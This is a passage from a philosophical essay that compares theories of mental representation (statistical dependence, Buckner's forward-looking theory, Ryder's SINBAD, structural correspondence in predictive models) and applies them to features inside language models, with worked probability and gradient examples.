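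Eliasmith argues more explicitly that it would be self-contradictory to look for a dependence between a state and something under a particular condition, such as a cat in good light, across all conditions, since the description already rules most of them out. But the calculation above isn't contradictory, because in each of the four cases there either is or isn't a cat in good light, and we can record whether the cell fires. Perhaps he means that we should hold a candidate fixed and vary the conditions around it. We can do this with a cat, but not with a cat in good light, because once we move it into poor light it no longer fits that description.

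This procedure excludes the unwanted candidate, provided we already know what counts as a condition. Eliasmith suggests counting any physical variable that relates the object to the observer, such as distance, illumination or relative velocity. He also considers leaving the definition to sciences such as psychophysics. Ryder's reply, which applies to both suggestions, is that whether good light merely helps a cell detect something depends on what the cell represents. If it represents cats in weak light, good light isn't ideal, and if it represents brightness, illumination isn't a background condition. Ryder also argues that we can't limit the candidates to categories we find natural, because a theory of content should help explain why our thoughts have those categories. I think he is right that Usher's and Eliasmith's conditions exclude the unwanted candidate only by assuming a distinction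 between objects and circumstances that statistical dependence doesn't provide.

### Nearer causes

The distality problem is harder for these theories. In the version Roche and Sober use, the nearest cause in the chain screens off the earlier ones from the state. That is, once we know whether the nearest cause occurred, the earlier ones make no further difference to the state's probability.

One of their theories assigns a state the content that makes the state most probable, which is Usher's rule for comparing objects. Suppose a cell fires 90 per cent of the time when a certain pattern of light reaches the eye and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If a cat produces that pattern in 80 per cent of cases, the cell fires for 74 per cent of cats:

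0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The pattern therefore scores higher than the cat. No choice of numbers can reverse this, because the cat affects the cell only through the pattern. The cell's firing rate when a cat is present must therefore lie between its rates with and without the pattern. Average mutual information has a similar limit, since the last link in a chain carries at least as much information about the state as any earlier link.

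Eliasmith's condition about the nervous system deals with part of the problem. Without it, the best candidate for a brain state's referent would probably be another brain state. The condition rules out activity in the retina, but not the light that reaches it. In *How Neurons Mean*, Eliasmith answers that the brain also ascribes properties such as being vicious, which make sense for dogs but not for photons. This seems promising because it considers how the brain uses a state as well as what triggers it. But he concedes that if we took the referents to be photons, we would probably describe the ascribed properties differently too. He then appeals to consistency with other sciences, where people talk about dogs and tables, so something other than statistical dependence still has to select the right object.

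### Present dependence in a language model

Usher's and Eliasmith's theories are about brains, so applying them to a language model means extending them. They can still be applied to a model with fixed weights, because researchers could run it on many passages and record when the Paris feature is active, without knowing anything about its training. On these theories, if two models had the same weights, their features would have the same contents even if the models were trained on different texts, whereas on Ryder's theory the contents might differ.

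It is less clear which passages to use. Suppose the feature is active on 95 per cent of guidebook passages about Paris and 40 per cent of football reports about it. The feature might then represent Paris, or it might represent Paris as guidebooks describe it. Eliasmith can borrow a list of viewing conditions for an eye from psychophysics, but for a language model somebody would have to decide whether genre is a viewing condition or part of the subject, and what mixture of genres counts as neutral.

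The problem of nearer causes is also more severe than it is for a brain. The weights and the tokens so far determine whether the feature is active, so the probability that it is active is one given any sequence from the class of token sequences that activate it. The probability is lower given a passage about any particular city, because some of those passages will fail to activate the feature. We might exclude tokens because they belong to the model's own computation, but the probability would also be one given the typed characters that the software converts into those sequences.

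Eliasmith's theory allows causal contact with distant things through language. He says that someone who has only heard moon rocks described is in causal contact with them, because energy passes from the rocks through the speaker to the listener. A text-trained model could be in contact with Paris in the same way. But this only makes the city a candidate for what the model's Paris feature represents, and the feature still depends more strongly on the text. Taken literally, both theories therefore imply that the feature represents the texts that activate it, so it could never be wrong.

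### Content from future correction

Buckner (2021), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, begins the case against history with the strict correlation that Dretske required during learning. Buckner considers this requirement unrealistic, because real learners make mistakes in training and keep improving for decades. But if a weaker correlation is enough, there are too many candidates for the content. A bird's feeding response might have correlated to some degree with houseflies, flies in general, prey, and small dark moving specks, all of which had some connection with reward.

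Buckner thinks Ryder is right about the importance of prediction but shouldn't look for content in the past. He worries that a fixed cluster of signs could explain a cell's past success just as well as the kind behind them. The earlier reply on Ryder's behalf was that a kind explains why a cell keeps finding new signs. Buckner makes that process central to his theory and looks for content in where it is leading.

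Buckner considers a state N that currently indicates a set of features F in an environment E. N's content is the property F+ that properly functioning error correction makes N systematically likely to indicate better in E, "if it is revised at all". A child who has met only house cats might call a tiger a "big kitty", as Buckner's three-year-old daughter did. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her history and her present abilities both seem to support the content *cat or tiger*. But she will predictably learn the difference, so on Buckner's theory her state already means *cat*, and she was wrong about the tiger.

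Buckner's mechanism is a network that predicts its own next input, taken from Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus. The network compares each prediction with the input that follows and adjusts its connections to reduce the error. It has to separate patterns that predict different outcomes, but because it has fewer internal units than inputs, it also has to merge patterns that predict the same outcome. Over time, its states settle on clusters of features that reliably occur together. Buckner thinks that for simple animals these clusters usually correspond to natural kinds.

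A system can tell that a state is wrong without first knowing what the state represents, so this account isn't circular. In Buckner's example, a decoy duck triggers an animal's duck state, which leads the animal to expect quacking and feathers. When they don't appear, the prediction has failed, and the animal may give more weight to quacking next time. It needs only to detect quacking and feathers, which Buckner assumes it can already do by simpler means. A bad revision will lead to more failed predictions, so a revision isn't correct just because the animal makes it.

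The theory also has a better answer to the problem of good light. If an animal's cat cell doesn't fire in the dark, the animal will be surprised to hear a meow, and the correction should make the cell respond to more cats in poor light, so its development is heading towards cats in general. The cell may always do better in good light, but good light doesn't explain why whiskers, purring and claws go together, so "cat in good light" isn't a separate cluster that learning would converge on. To complete the reply, Buckner would need to say precisely which clusters count, and he leaves open which statistical measure applies at the end of learning.

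### Frogs and ravens

Buckner wants his theory to help settle disputes about animals. A frog will snap at pellets that look like flies. If it never learns to stop, however many it swallows, Buckner concludes that it has no state with the ambitious content *fly*, although it may have simpler contents. He quotes Fodor's observation that people sometimes swat at things that only look like flies but, unlike frogs, can recover from the mistake.

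Chimpanzees are a more difficult case. In an experiment by Brian Hare and colleagues, a low-ranking chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one, and tended to take food that a barrier hid from its rival. Some researchers concluded that chimpanzees represent what others see. Sceptics accepted the data but replied that the animals could be responding only to the rival's line of gaze.

Buckner suggests that an animal that represents seeing should be able to learn new signs of it, including signs that don't involve gaze. He tested this with Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber on ravens, which hide food and guard it more carefully when another raven is watching. The researchers first taught ravens to look through a peephole to find food that a person was hiding. Each raven then hid its own food next to a closed window with an open peephole, while a loudspeaker played sounds of another raven.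 The birds behaved as they did when a rival could see them through an open window, and differently from when the window was closed with no open peephole. They had never hidden food near an open peephole before, and there was no gaze to observe.

This is good evidence that the ravens weren't relying only on visible gaze, although Buckner notes that some sceptics remain unconvinced. He also concludes that the ravens represented seeing even before they learned about peepholes. The experiment alone can't establish that, because someone with a history-based theory could say that the ravens' state first represented gaze and acquired a broader content when they learned to use the peephole. We can't choose between the two descriptions without already having a view about whether future learning helps to determine present content.

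Future learning may also not favour one outcome. Buckner accepts that the child's cat state might be halfway between representing cats and representing tigers, in which case learning would probably split it in two. It might also come to represent tigers through a series of unlikely revisions. He treats these possibilities as questions for research, but they mean that a state may have no single content until more learning has taken place.

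### What can still correct a frozen model?

Next-token prediction resembles the learning Buckner has in mind. He excludes networks that need a programmer to supply the right answers, but in pretraining the next token is already in the text. Training constantly revised the model's features, and Buckner could say that during training the Paris feature represented whatever those revisions were tuning it to.

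The revisions stop when the weights are frozen. The words "if it is revised at all" might still cover this case, since we can ask what would happen if training resumed. But Buckner also says that when agents can't improve even with strong evidence of their mistakes, we shouldn't attribute more ambitious contents to their states than their best discriminations can support. So we have to decide which abilities to correct errors still count as the model's own.

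If the system is just the network in use, it resembles the frog, because nothing uses its prediction errors to change the weights. It will keep mistaking the same passages about Paris, Texas, for passages about the French capital. Buckner also allows for simpler kinds of content based on what a state indicates. The Paris feature could still have content of this kind, and would then represent something like the patterns of text it can distinguish.

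We could instead count the training procedure as part of the system. Researchers could then train copies of the model further and see how the feature changes, but the result would depend on the texts they chose. A copy trained on more of the original corpus might learn to exclude Paris, Texas, while one trained on Texan newspapers might tune the same feature to it. A model that nobody is training has no further texts to learn from, so we would have to stipulate some. The ability to revise the feature would also belong partly to the engineers, whereas Buckner's theory requires the agent to be able to detect its own errors.

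A third possibility is correction within a conversation. Suppose a passage mentions Paris, and the model continues as if it were about France. The text then mentions Dallas, and the model's later predictions shift to Texas. No weights have changed, and the feature computes the same function on a longer input, so this isn't a revision in Buckner's sense. If the next conversation starts in the same way, the model will make the same mistake. But Buckner assigns contents to whole agents and uses behaviour to test them, and a model that uses new cues correctly for the rest of a conversation is doing more than the frog can. At most, this supports assigning a temporary content to the model's overall state in that conversation, not a lasting content to the feature.

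Oddly, the theory implies that the Paris feature might represent a city just before the engineers stop training and only patterns of text just after, even though the model's weights and the feature's effects on its predictions are the same. Buckner could accept this, because he thinks attributions of content should help predict how an agent will revise its representations, and after training there are no more revisions to predict. But anyone who wants to explain what the finished model does with the feature has reason to look for a different theory.

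### One feature, three contents

Usher offers a case meant to separate his theory from history-based ones. He cites an experiment in which monkeys learned to sort pictures of cats and dogs, then learned to sort them by a different property. For illustration, he supposes that this property was having long legs. Some cells that had responded to cats changed their responses to suit the new task. Usher says that these cells now represent long-legged animals, whereas on a historical theory they probably still represent cats. But that needn't follow on Ryder's theory, on which a cell represents whatever explains its present degree of matching. If relearning has replaced the old connections, the cell no longer represents cats.

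The three theories can be told apart only when a state's responses change without any learning. Suppose that all three apply to language models, and that a model has a Paris feature that came to help prediction because of the French capital. An engineer then makes a faulty edit to an earlier layer, and the feature becomes active on 70 per cent of passages about Paris, Texas, 30 per cent of passages about the French capital, 20 per cent of passages about Paris, the prince of Troy, and almost nothing else. The engineer is about to resume training on a collection of Greek myths that mentions neither city. Tests on copies of the model show that this training reliably tunes the feature to the prince.

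On Ryder's theory, the feature represents Paris, France, because that city explains the feature's success in training. The edit is like the rock that fell into the scale modeler. On Usher's theory, the feature represents Paris, Texas, at least if the candidates are the two cities and the prince, because a passage about the Texan city is now the most likely to activate it. On Buckner's theory, it represents the prince, because error correction will make it indicate him better.

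I think Ryder's answer is the most useful for explaining what the model does before training resumes. The edit didn't change the later layers, which still respond to the feature by raising the probability of words such as "Seine" and "Louvre". Those are bad predictions for a passage about Texas, and we can explain them by saying that the model has mistaken one city for the other. On Usher's theory, however, the feature has identified the passage correctly.

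## Theories that take content from the structure of a predictive model

Ryder's theory uses training history to explain why the edited Paris feature is wrong about passages on Paris, Texas. Another family of theories could explain the error by the feature's connections to the rest of the model. On these theories, an internal structure represents part of the world by resembling it, and a single state gets its content from its place in that structure.

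### Predicting input from hidden causes

Most of this work concerns predictive processing, a theory in neuroscience on which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. Different causes can produce the same signal, so the brain has to guess which one did. *Predictive coding and representationalism* (Gładziejewski 2015) gives the example of a striped orange shape that might be a tiger or a plush toy. On this theory, the brain tells them apart using a generative model, which represents how hidden causes produce the signals that reach the senses. For each cause, the model has a prior probability (how common the cause is) and likelihoods (how probable the cause makes various signals).

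Kiefer and Hohwy (2017), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, illustrate the reasoning with a dog and a sheep. Suppose an animal is out of sight in a field where sheep are four times as common as dogs, and the brain receives a barking sound, e. A dog would make such a sound half the time and a sheep only 2 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

P(dog | e) / P(sheep | e) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.02 × 0.8) = 6.25

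The probability of a dog is therefore about 86 per cent.

With many interacting causes, the exact calculation is often too hard. The theory holds that the brain approximates it by reducing prediction error, the difference between predicted and actual input. If m is the brain's present estimate of some quantity and e is now a new measurement of it, the correction is:

new m = m + [πₗ / (πₚ + πₗ)] × (e − m)

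Here πₚ is the precision (the inverse of variance) of the old estimate, and πₗ is the precision of the new evidence. Suppose the brain estimates that the dog is 10 metres away, and a new bark suggests 16. If the old estimate is twice as precise as the new evidence, the brain corrects a third of the 6-metre error and revises its estimate to 12 metres.

How large the correction should be depends on the circumstances. When the dog's owner is around, the dog may be out for a walk, so the brain should give new sounds more weight. The model therefore needs a variable for the owner, which changes more slowly than the dog's position and affects how the brain treats evidence about that position. Kiefer and Hohwy therefore describe a hierarchy of variables, with slower causes at higher levels. A prediction error can lead the brain to revise its current hypothesis or, over a longer period, the model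 itself. An animal can also reduce the error by acting to make its prediction come true.

Language models also learn from prediction errors during training. But nobody built variables for hidden causes into them, so researchers have to find out whether any activations serve as such variables.

### What it takes for two structures to match

A structural correspondence is a match between two patterns of relations. Gładziejewski takes his definition from the philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. At least some internal states must pair one-to-one with outside objects, and at least some relations among the states must pair one-to-one with relations among the objects. Whenever a relation holds between states, the paired relation must hold between the paired objects.

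For example, suppose that three internal states, a, b and c, are points in an activation space, and that A, B and C are towns:

| States | Distance between them | Towns | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 3 units | A and B | 30 km |
| b and c | 4 units | B and C | 40 km |
| a and c | 5 units | A and C | 50 km |

If we pair each state with the town that has the same letter, relative distance in activation space matches relative distance on the ground. Someone who could measure only the states could therefore work out that town A is closer to town B than to town C. Ryder uses a stricter notion, isomorphism, which requires that every element have a partner and that a relation hold on one side if and only if its partner holds on the other. Gładziejewski prefers the weaker notion because brains, like maps, leave some things out and distort others.

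In a generative model, the relations are causal and probabilistic. Gładziejewski describes three ways such a model can resemble the world. Its likelihoods can match the probabilities with which causes produce sensory signals, its variables can influence one another over time as the causes do, and its priors can match how common the causes are. A variable for tigers would therefore be linked to stripes and roars, and also to a variable for humans, because humans tend to run away from tigers.

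Taking content from a model's structure helps with the problem of nearer causes. Statistical dependence favoured the pattern of light at the eye over the tiger that produced it. But the links between a tiger variable and the model's other variables match what tigers do, such as chasing people, and not what patterns of light do.

### Why resemblance needs a supplement

The three states above match the three towns, but they also match any other three towns the same distances apart. If only the order of the distances matters, they match any three towns with three unequal distances, because we can always pair the states with the towns so that the distances fall in the same order. In that case they also match three people whose heights differ by unequal amounts.

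Adding more states and relations makes chance matches rarer, but only if we limit what counts as a relation. If any list of pairs counts, we can give any large enough collection of objects whatever structure we want by choosing the pairs. The mathematician Max Newman raised this kind of concern in 1928. Kiefer and Hohwy add that if a map resembles a town, the town also resembles the map, but it doesn't represent the map.

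Gładziejewski therefore looks at what people do with maps. A map resembles some terrain, guides its user's actions, can do so when the terrain is out of sight, and lets the user detect mistakes when those actions fail. He argues that generative models have all four properties, and that having only some of them wouldn't make something a representation. A key has to match the structure of its lock, for example, but nobody would say it represents the lock.

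These conditions also help select a target, because a walker's success depends on the map's resemblance to the place she is walking in. But they don't always select the right one. In Ryder's example, a map of Oconomowoc, Wisconsin, also resembles Blow-me-down, Newfoundland, in layout. If someone takes it to Blow-me-down and finds her way around, its resemblance to Blow-me-down explains her success. Ryder would still call it a map of Oconomowoc, because that is the town whose layout it is supposed to match.

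Gładziejewski distinguishes an inaccurate map from an accurate one that the user misapplies, as when someone in Brooklyn thinks she is in Upper Manhattan. On his account, an error must also make actions less successful on average. The walker in Blow-me-down seems to be misapplying an accurate map, yet her actions succeed. So a theory based only on resemblance and successful use has difficulty explaining why she has made a mistake at all.

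### Possible worlds and actual ones

Kiefer and Hohwy object to tying content too closely to an animal's surroundings, because people can also find routes through imaginary places. They propose that generative models represent possible worlds in the first instance. Each part of a model gets its content from its role within the model, and perception and action let us compare the whole model with the actual world. On this view, a state usually carries information about what it represents, but this results from the model's structure and doesn't make the state a representation.

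They distinguish two standards for error. One is internal and compares the brain's estimate, q, with the probabilities, p, that exact reasoning from its own model would give. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q log₂(q / p)

In the example of the barking sound, exact reasoning gave an 86 per cent probability that the animal was a dog. If the brain instead settled on even odds, the divergence would be about 0.54 bits. A divergence of zero means that the brain has reached the conclusion its model supports, but the animal might still be a sheep that makes a barking sound. They therefore also discuss an objective standard, which compares the content with the facts.

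Kiefer and Hohwy disagree with Ryder about what determines a model's target. Ryder uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam about XYZ, a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical structure. A person who grew up around XYZ could have the same internal model as a person who grew up around water. Ryder concludes that resemblance can't explain why one thinks about water and the other about XYZ. Kiefer and Hohwy could reply that the two models have the same content and that we compare them with different surroundings. But then something else has to determine which surroundings are relevant.

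On Ryder's theory, what a cell represents depends partly on its learning history. His models also have to mirror the world, but two cells with the same place in the same structure can represent different things if different sources tuned them. For example, two language models might have features for three towns that stand in the same relations, though one model learned from an atlas and the other from a novel about invented towns. On Kiefer and Hohwy's view the features could have the same contents, but on Ryder's they would not.

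Kiefer and Hohwy do use learning to help explain how the structure arises. In photographs, correlations between pixels reveal edges, correlations between edges reveal shapes, and correlations between shapes reveal objects. A network can learn each level from the one below without anyone labelling the objects. They conclude that the dependencies among the network's states come to mirror those in the source of the data, which they take to be the world. Treating the world as the source seems reasonable for photographs. For text, the source could be the world, what writers believe, or the patterns in how they use words, and these share much of their structure.

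### Structural correspondences in language models

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) addresses this difficulty. It begins with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps an underwater cable and learns to imitate the messages two people send each other. Bender and Koller think the octopus could learn when to send the word "coconut" without knowing what a coconut is, since it can't connect the word with the thing. A reviewer suggested to Williams that a model's states might carry information about coconuts indirectly, through the word. Williams doesn't rule this out, but replies that people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or in the past.

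A structural theory seems to offer a better reply, because a model could match the structure of the world without direct contact with it. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found evidence of such a match for colour. They gave three language models prompts that contained colour words and compared the resulting activations with a standard three-dimensional colour space. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant. Other researchers have found activations that match the order of historical events or the layout of places.

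But a model's activations might match the world by coincidence, or as a side effect of matching language. People use "turquoise" and "teal" in similar sentences because the colours are similar, so a model that tracked only how people use the words would still have activations that resemble the space of colours. Williams concludes that a correspondence grounds content only if the model exploits it, and divides this requirement into two conditions.

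One condition is causal sensitivity, which requires the model's later processing to respond to the relations between the states. If differences in colour between someone's neurons happened to mirror something in her environment, they still wouldn't represent it, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons.

Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) on questions about capital cities as evidence of causal sensitivity. When a model answered one of these questions, certain layers added a vector to the activations, which changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers then added the same vector while the model processed other countries, and it changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and in many others it only raised the capital's rank among the possible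 outputs. Williams also has to speculate that the model computes the offset from "France" to "Paris" and applies it to "Poland". Without that assumption, the experiment shows that the model uses a vector, but not that it responds to a relation between two states.

The other condition is success relevance, which requires the model's success to depend on how well its internal structure matches the target. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this match wouldn't explain why the frog catches flies.

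Applying this condition requires knowing what counts as success for a language model. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people have heard the news. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Williams looks to the model's history and counts an outcome as a success if it helped to stabilise the model's behaviour. Next-token training rewards probable continuations, even when they are false. Training on human ratings can reward an answer for being true or helpful, so a model trained this way can acquire tasks that involve getting facts right.

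A model trained only to predict text could still predict well by exploiting a match between its activations and the world. For example, it might start from the correct capital and then adjust its answer to imitate a writer who is bad at geography. Alternatively, it might rely only on associations between words. To find out which, Williams proposes changing the activations to match more closely either the real relations between countries and capitals or the word statistics. These can differ, since "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". If the model exploits the real relations, shifting its activations toward those relations should improve its predictions more than shifting them toward the word statistics.

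According to Williams, nobody has run this test in full. Chen and colleagues (2023) came close when they moved two models' activations for city names towards or away from the values that matched the cities' true coordinates. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the right country, and moving them closer helped slightly. But they didn't do the same with word statistics, and they scored answers by whether they were true. Williams argues that the answers should be scored by probability, because neither model had been trained on human feedback.

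Even the full test might not show that a model's content is about the world itself. Most writers who mention Australia and Sydney together know that the capital is Canberra, so the test can separate the facts from crude word association, but not from what writers believe. When facts and beliefs differ, as in the Kraków example, a model that matches the beliefs will usually predict text better. By Williams's own standard of success, this favours the view that the model represents the writers' version of the world rather than the world itself. Williams claims only that real-world content is a live empirical possibility, and the argument supports that. Showing that a model trained only on text has such content would take a different comparison.

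Yetman has a more general objection to defining representation in terms of success. If he used a map of Toronto upside down, he would reliably get lost, but he would still have a map of Toronto. This objection has less force against Williams, because training determines what counts as success. If engineers trained a model to name wrong capitals, the false answers would count as successes, and an internal map that matched the real capitals could help the model avoid naming them. The objection would still apply to a model that began to misuse its internal map after training, unless Williams allowed the map to keep the content it acquired earlier.

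### A single feature or a whole system?

On Kiefer and Hohwy's view, the whole structure resembles the world, and a part gets its content by corresponding to a part of what the whole represents. We therefore can't determine the content of one part without determining the contents of the others. An isolated Paris feature that is either on or off has no internal structure to match to anything, so we could pair it with any object. To assign it content on these theories, we need its relations to features for France, the Seine and so on, and evidence that the model uses those relations.

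This makes the usual evidence about features less informative than it looks. A feature that is active on passages about Paris may be only what the philosopher William Ramsey calls a receptor, a state that something reliably triggers. Ramsey argues that receptors are mere links in a causal chain. Kiefer and Hohwy give a similar answer to the philosopher Nico Orlandi, who claims that the priors and likelihoods in a predictive brain are just biases in its processing. They accept that priors and likelihoods aren't like maps individually, but argue that the network they belong to is like a map.

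A single feature can sometimes have enough structure to represent something without help from other features. If a direction in activation space orders events by date, the order of the points along it can match the order of the events. The feature can then represent time, provided that the model exploits the match. The Paris feature could represent something in this way only if its different strengths corresponded to different amounts of some quantity, such as distance from the city.

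A match between whole structures can also leave open what each part represents. Suppose that states b and c are each 3 units from a and 4 units from each other, and that towns B and C are each 30 km from A and 40 km from each other. Pairing b with B and c with C gives as good a match as pairing b with C and c with B. If b were linked to a feature for a river and only one of the towns had a river, that link could determine which town b represents. Without such a difference, resemblance doesn't determine this. Ryder could settle it by asking which town explains how b came to help with prediction.

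If resemblance comes in degrees, a small change to one feature needn't change every feature's content, even if each content depends on the others. When a mapmaker puts one town in the wrong place, the dot still represents that town, because the best match for the rest of the map leaves only that town for the dot to represent. Similarly, passages about Texas now activate the edited Paris feature, but its links to features for France and the Louvre still match the French capital better than any other city. A structural theory can therefore imply, as Ryder's does, that the model has made a mistake, without appealing to the feature's history.

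The theory needs a rule for cases where more of the links are wrong. Kiefer and Hohwy provisionally count two networks as similar to any degree only if there is a strict homomorphism between them, a mapping that carries every link in one network to a link in the other. If we apply this to the mapping from the model to the world, one spurious link could prevent a match. Gładziejewski's definition is looser and requires only some of the states and relations to match. But a feature with half its links to France and half to Texas could then match both cities, and the definition wouldn't determine whether it represented one, both or neither.

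## Finding the parts of a language model that the theories need

Each of these theories assigns content to some part of a system, and Ryder's theory also depends on how that part learned. The part is a cell or a group of cells in a brain, but it is less obvious what it is in a transformer, which has no clear counterpart to a dendrite. Ryder wrote about the cortex, and nobody appears to have published work applying his theory to language models, so the mapping below is extrapolated from his texts.

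The mapping assumes that training can give a network's states functions, and through them contents, which some philosophers dispute. Ryder's version of this assumption suits transformers fairly well. He compares learning to his scale modeler, which shapes each replica directly from a template. Other philosophers treat learning as a form of natural selection, in which variants compete and the successful ones survive, but Ryder thinks this is at best a very incomplete account of how brains learn. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a transformer, is closer to the scale modeler, because it calculates from each batch of text how to change every parameter instead of producing variants and keeping the best.

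| Role in the SINBAD theory | Nearest candidate in a transformer |
|---|---|
| The cell that has content | A single unit, or a direction in activation space |
| Separate dendrites that learn to match | The context and the text that follows it |
| Matching success | How much the unit or direction lowers the prediction penalty |
| The source that served as the template | Whatever makes context and continuation informative about each other |
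| The cell's learning history | The training texts and the changes they made to the parameters |

The second row needs the most defence, because the dendrites belong to the cell, while the context and the continuation belong to the text.

### One loss for the whole network

A unit in a transformer adds up many weighted inputs and passes on the result, usually after a simple nonlinear step. Nothing divides its inputs into groups that have to agree. Training instead adjusts every weight in the network to lower a single quantity, the penalty for poor next-token predictions, called the cross-entropy loss.

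To see what this does to one unit, let a be the unit's activity and y the token that actually comes next. The model gives every token v a score and converts the scores into probabilities p(v). Let e(v) be the amount by which the score of v rises for a small increase in a. With natural logarithms, the loss is L = −ln p(y), and its gradient on the unit is:

∂L/∂a = Σ p(v) e(v) − e(y)

The sum over the whole vocabulary is the unit's average effect on the tokens' scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. The last term is the unit's effect on the score of the token that actually came next. If that effect is larger than the average, the gradient is negative, and training changes the weights to make the unit more active in similar contexts. If it is smaller, training makes the unit less active in those contexts.

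Suppose the text so far is "the Louvre stands on the right bank of the", and the model gives "Seine" a probability of 0.6, "river" 0.3 and "Thames" 0.1. Each extra unit of activity raises the score of "Seine" by 2, does not change that of "river", and lowers that of "Thames" by 1. The average of these changes, weighted by probability, is 1.1. If "Seine" comes next, the gradient is 1.1 − 2 = −0.9, a fairly strong push towards more activity.

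Now suppose that other parts of the model had already raised the probability of "Seine" to 0.99 and left 0.005 for each alternative. The average would become 1.975 and the gradient only −0.025. The unit would have the same effect on the scores as before, but training would almost have stopped strengthening it, because the rest of the network already predicts "Seine". By contrast, a SINBAD dendrite's learning rule moves it towards whatever the other dendrites are already contributing.

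(In a full model, the activity at one position also affects predictions at later positions, so the gradient is a sum of such terms over the tokens that follow.)

The global loss also lets a unit combine unrelated inputs. For example, a unit that raises the score of "bank" after text about fishing and after text about loans will lower the loss in both cases, since "bank" can mean the side of a river or a lender. A SINBAD cell with one dendrite connected to fishing words and another to loan words could never get them to match, because fishing and loans don't predict each other. Ryder infers a single source from the agreement among a cell's inputs, and this inference fails for a unit whose inputs didn't have to agree.

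### Context and continuation as two branches

The inference has a better chance if the two branches are the text before a certain point and the text after it. Let X be the context and Y the next token. The model's average loss, in bits, is then:

average loss = H(Y) − I(X, Y) + D

H(Y) is the entropy of the next token without conditioning on the context, and I(X, Y) is the mutual information between context and token. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, and is zero for a perfect predictor. A model that ignored the context could achieve a loss no lower than H(Y), while a perfect predictor would reach H(Y) − I(X, Y), so the mutual information is the most that using the context can lower the loss.

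For example, suppose that half of all texts are about Paris and half are about London. An early clue points to the right city nine times in ten, and a river named later belongs to the right city nine times in ten. The clue and the river then agree 82 per cent of the time. Seeing the clue reduces the uncertainty about the river from 1 bit to about 0.68, so the two have about 0.32 bits of mutual information. But if someone already knew which city the text was about, seeing the clue would not reduce their uncertainty about the river any further. The city screens off the correlation between the clue and the river, as birds did for beaks and feathers.

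The transformer's last layer makes the comparison closer. It turns the context into a vector (a list of numbers), h, and holds a learned vector, u(v), for each token v in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product u(v) · h, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. Training therefore fits a function of the context and a function of the next token to each other, much as Favorov and Kursun's objective fits a function of a cell's own inputs to correlate with a function of its surroundings.

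Contrastive predictive coding, a training method that Aaron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses this idea more directly. One network summarises the past, for example the last second of a recording, and another encodes possible continuations. The system has to pick the true continuation from N candidates, the rest of which come from elsewhere in the data. If its average loss is L bits, the mutual information between past and future is at least log₂N − L bits. With eight candidates and a loss of 1 bit, the mutual information is at least 2 bits. The method is related to Becker and Hinton's, but it uses past and future where theirs uses neighbouring patches of an image.

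Next-token prediction is also a contrastive task, with the whole vocabulary as the candidates. Its ideal scores differ slightly from those in contrastive predictive coding, because they reflect how likely a token is in this context rather than how much likelier it is here than in general. A common word like "the" therefore has a higher baseline score than a rare one like "Seine".

Joint-embedding predictive models, a design that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, come even closer to SINBAD. One network encodes part of the data, another encodes a second part, and a predictor computes an estimate of the second code from the first. Training can minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual second codes, which resembles the difference between two dendrites' outputs. Like SINBAD, these models need an extra mechanism to stop the two sides from matching by giving constant outputs.

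Such a model may leave out of its codes whatever it can't predict. But a language model has to assign probabilities to exact tokens, so its loss is higher when it fails to predict whether a writer will choose "big" or "large". It will use some of its capacity to predict such choices as well as it can, and some of its features may have sources that concern only wording.

A more serious problem affects all three methods. They match context and continuation at the output, but the units inside still learn from one global loss. The fact that Paris makes a context informative about what follows is a fact about the text, and doesn't yet give any particular unit a content. The missing step could be a measure of what each unit contributes. Researchers can switch a unit off, or remove a direction from the activations, and see how much the loss rises:

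contribution = loss without the unit − loss with it

On the extended theory, the unit would represent the source that explains this contribution. A Paris feature would lower the loss on passages about the French capital and perhaps raise it on passages about Paris, Texas, so the Texan city would correspond to the dog that misled the cat cell. The measure can understate a unit's contribution, because if two units do the same job, switching off either one may barely raise the loss, even though the model depends on the pair.

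### Agreement that comes from inside the model

A source of correlation is interesting only if it lies outside the system. Two sets of inputs can also be correlated because they overlap, which Favorov and Kursun call an internal and trivial source of mutual information.

In a transformer, every layer reads from a shared list of activations, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Suppose a researcher finds two units that are active on the same passages about Paris and takes their agreement as evidence of a common source in the world. The units may agree only because both read a single Paris component that an earlier layer wrote into the stream, in which case the researcher has counted one piece of evidence twice.

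The split between context and continuation mostly avoids the problem. During training, a language model's prediction at each position uses the tokens up to that position and none after it, so the next token isn't an input to its own prediction. Context and continuation are therefore separate in roughly the way Favorov and Kursun require.

The separation can still fail where software cuts words into tokens. If "vans" becomes "v" and "ans", the first piece predicts the second partly because the tokenizer made the cut there, so their shared source is partly the model's own input machinery. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports, for example, a feature in Pythia, a family of small open models, that responds to the fragment "ans" in various contexts, including "vans". With copied text, the shared source is outside the model, but it is a document rather than what the document is about. The first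 half of a standard software licence, for instance, predicts the second half because both come from the same document.

Favorov and Kursun note that long-range connections in the cortex come from far enough away to avoid overlap, but near enough to reflect the same things in the environment. Researchers could apply the same idea by testing whether a feature at one position still helps to predict text several sentences later. A feature for Paris should still help if the passage stays on the subject, while a feature for "ans" should help little.

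### Which vehicle did training tune?

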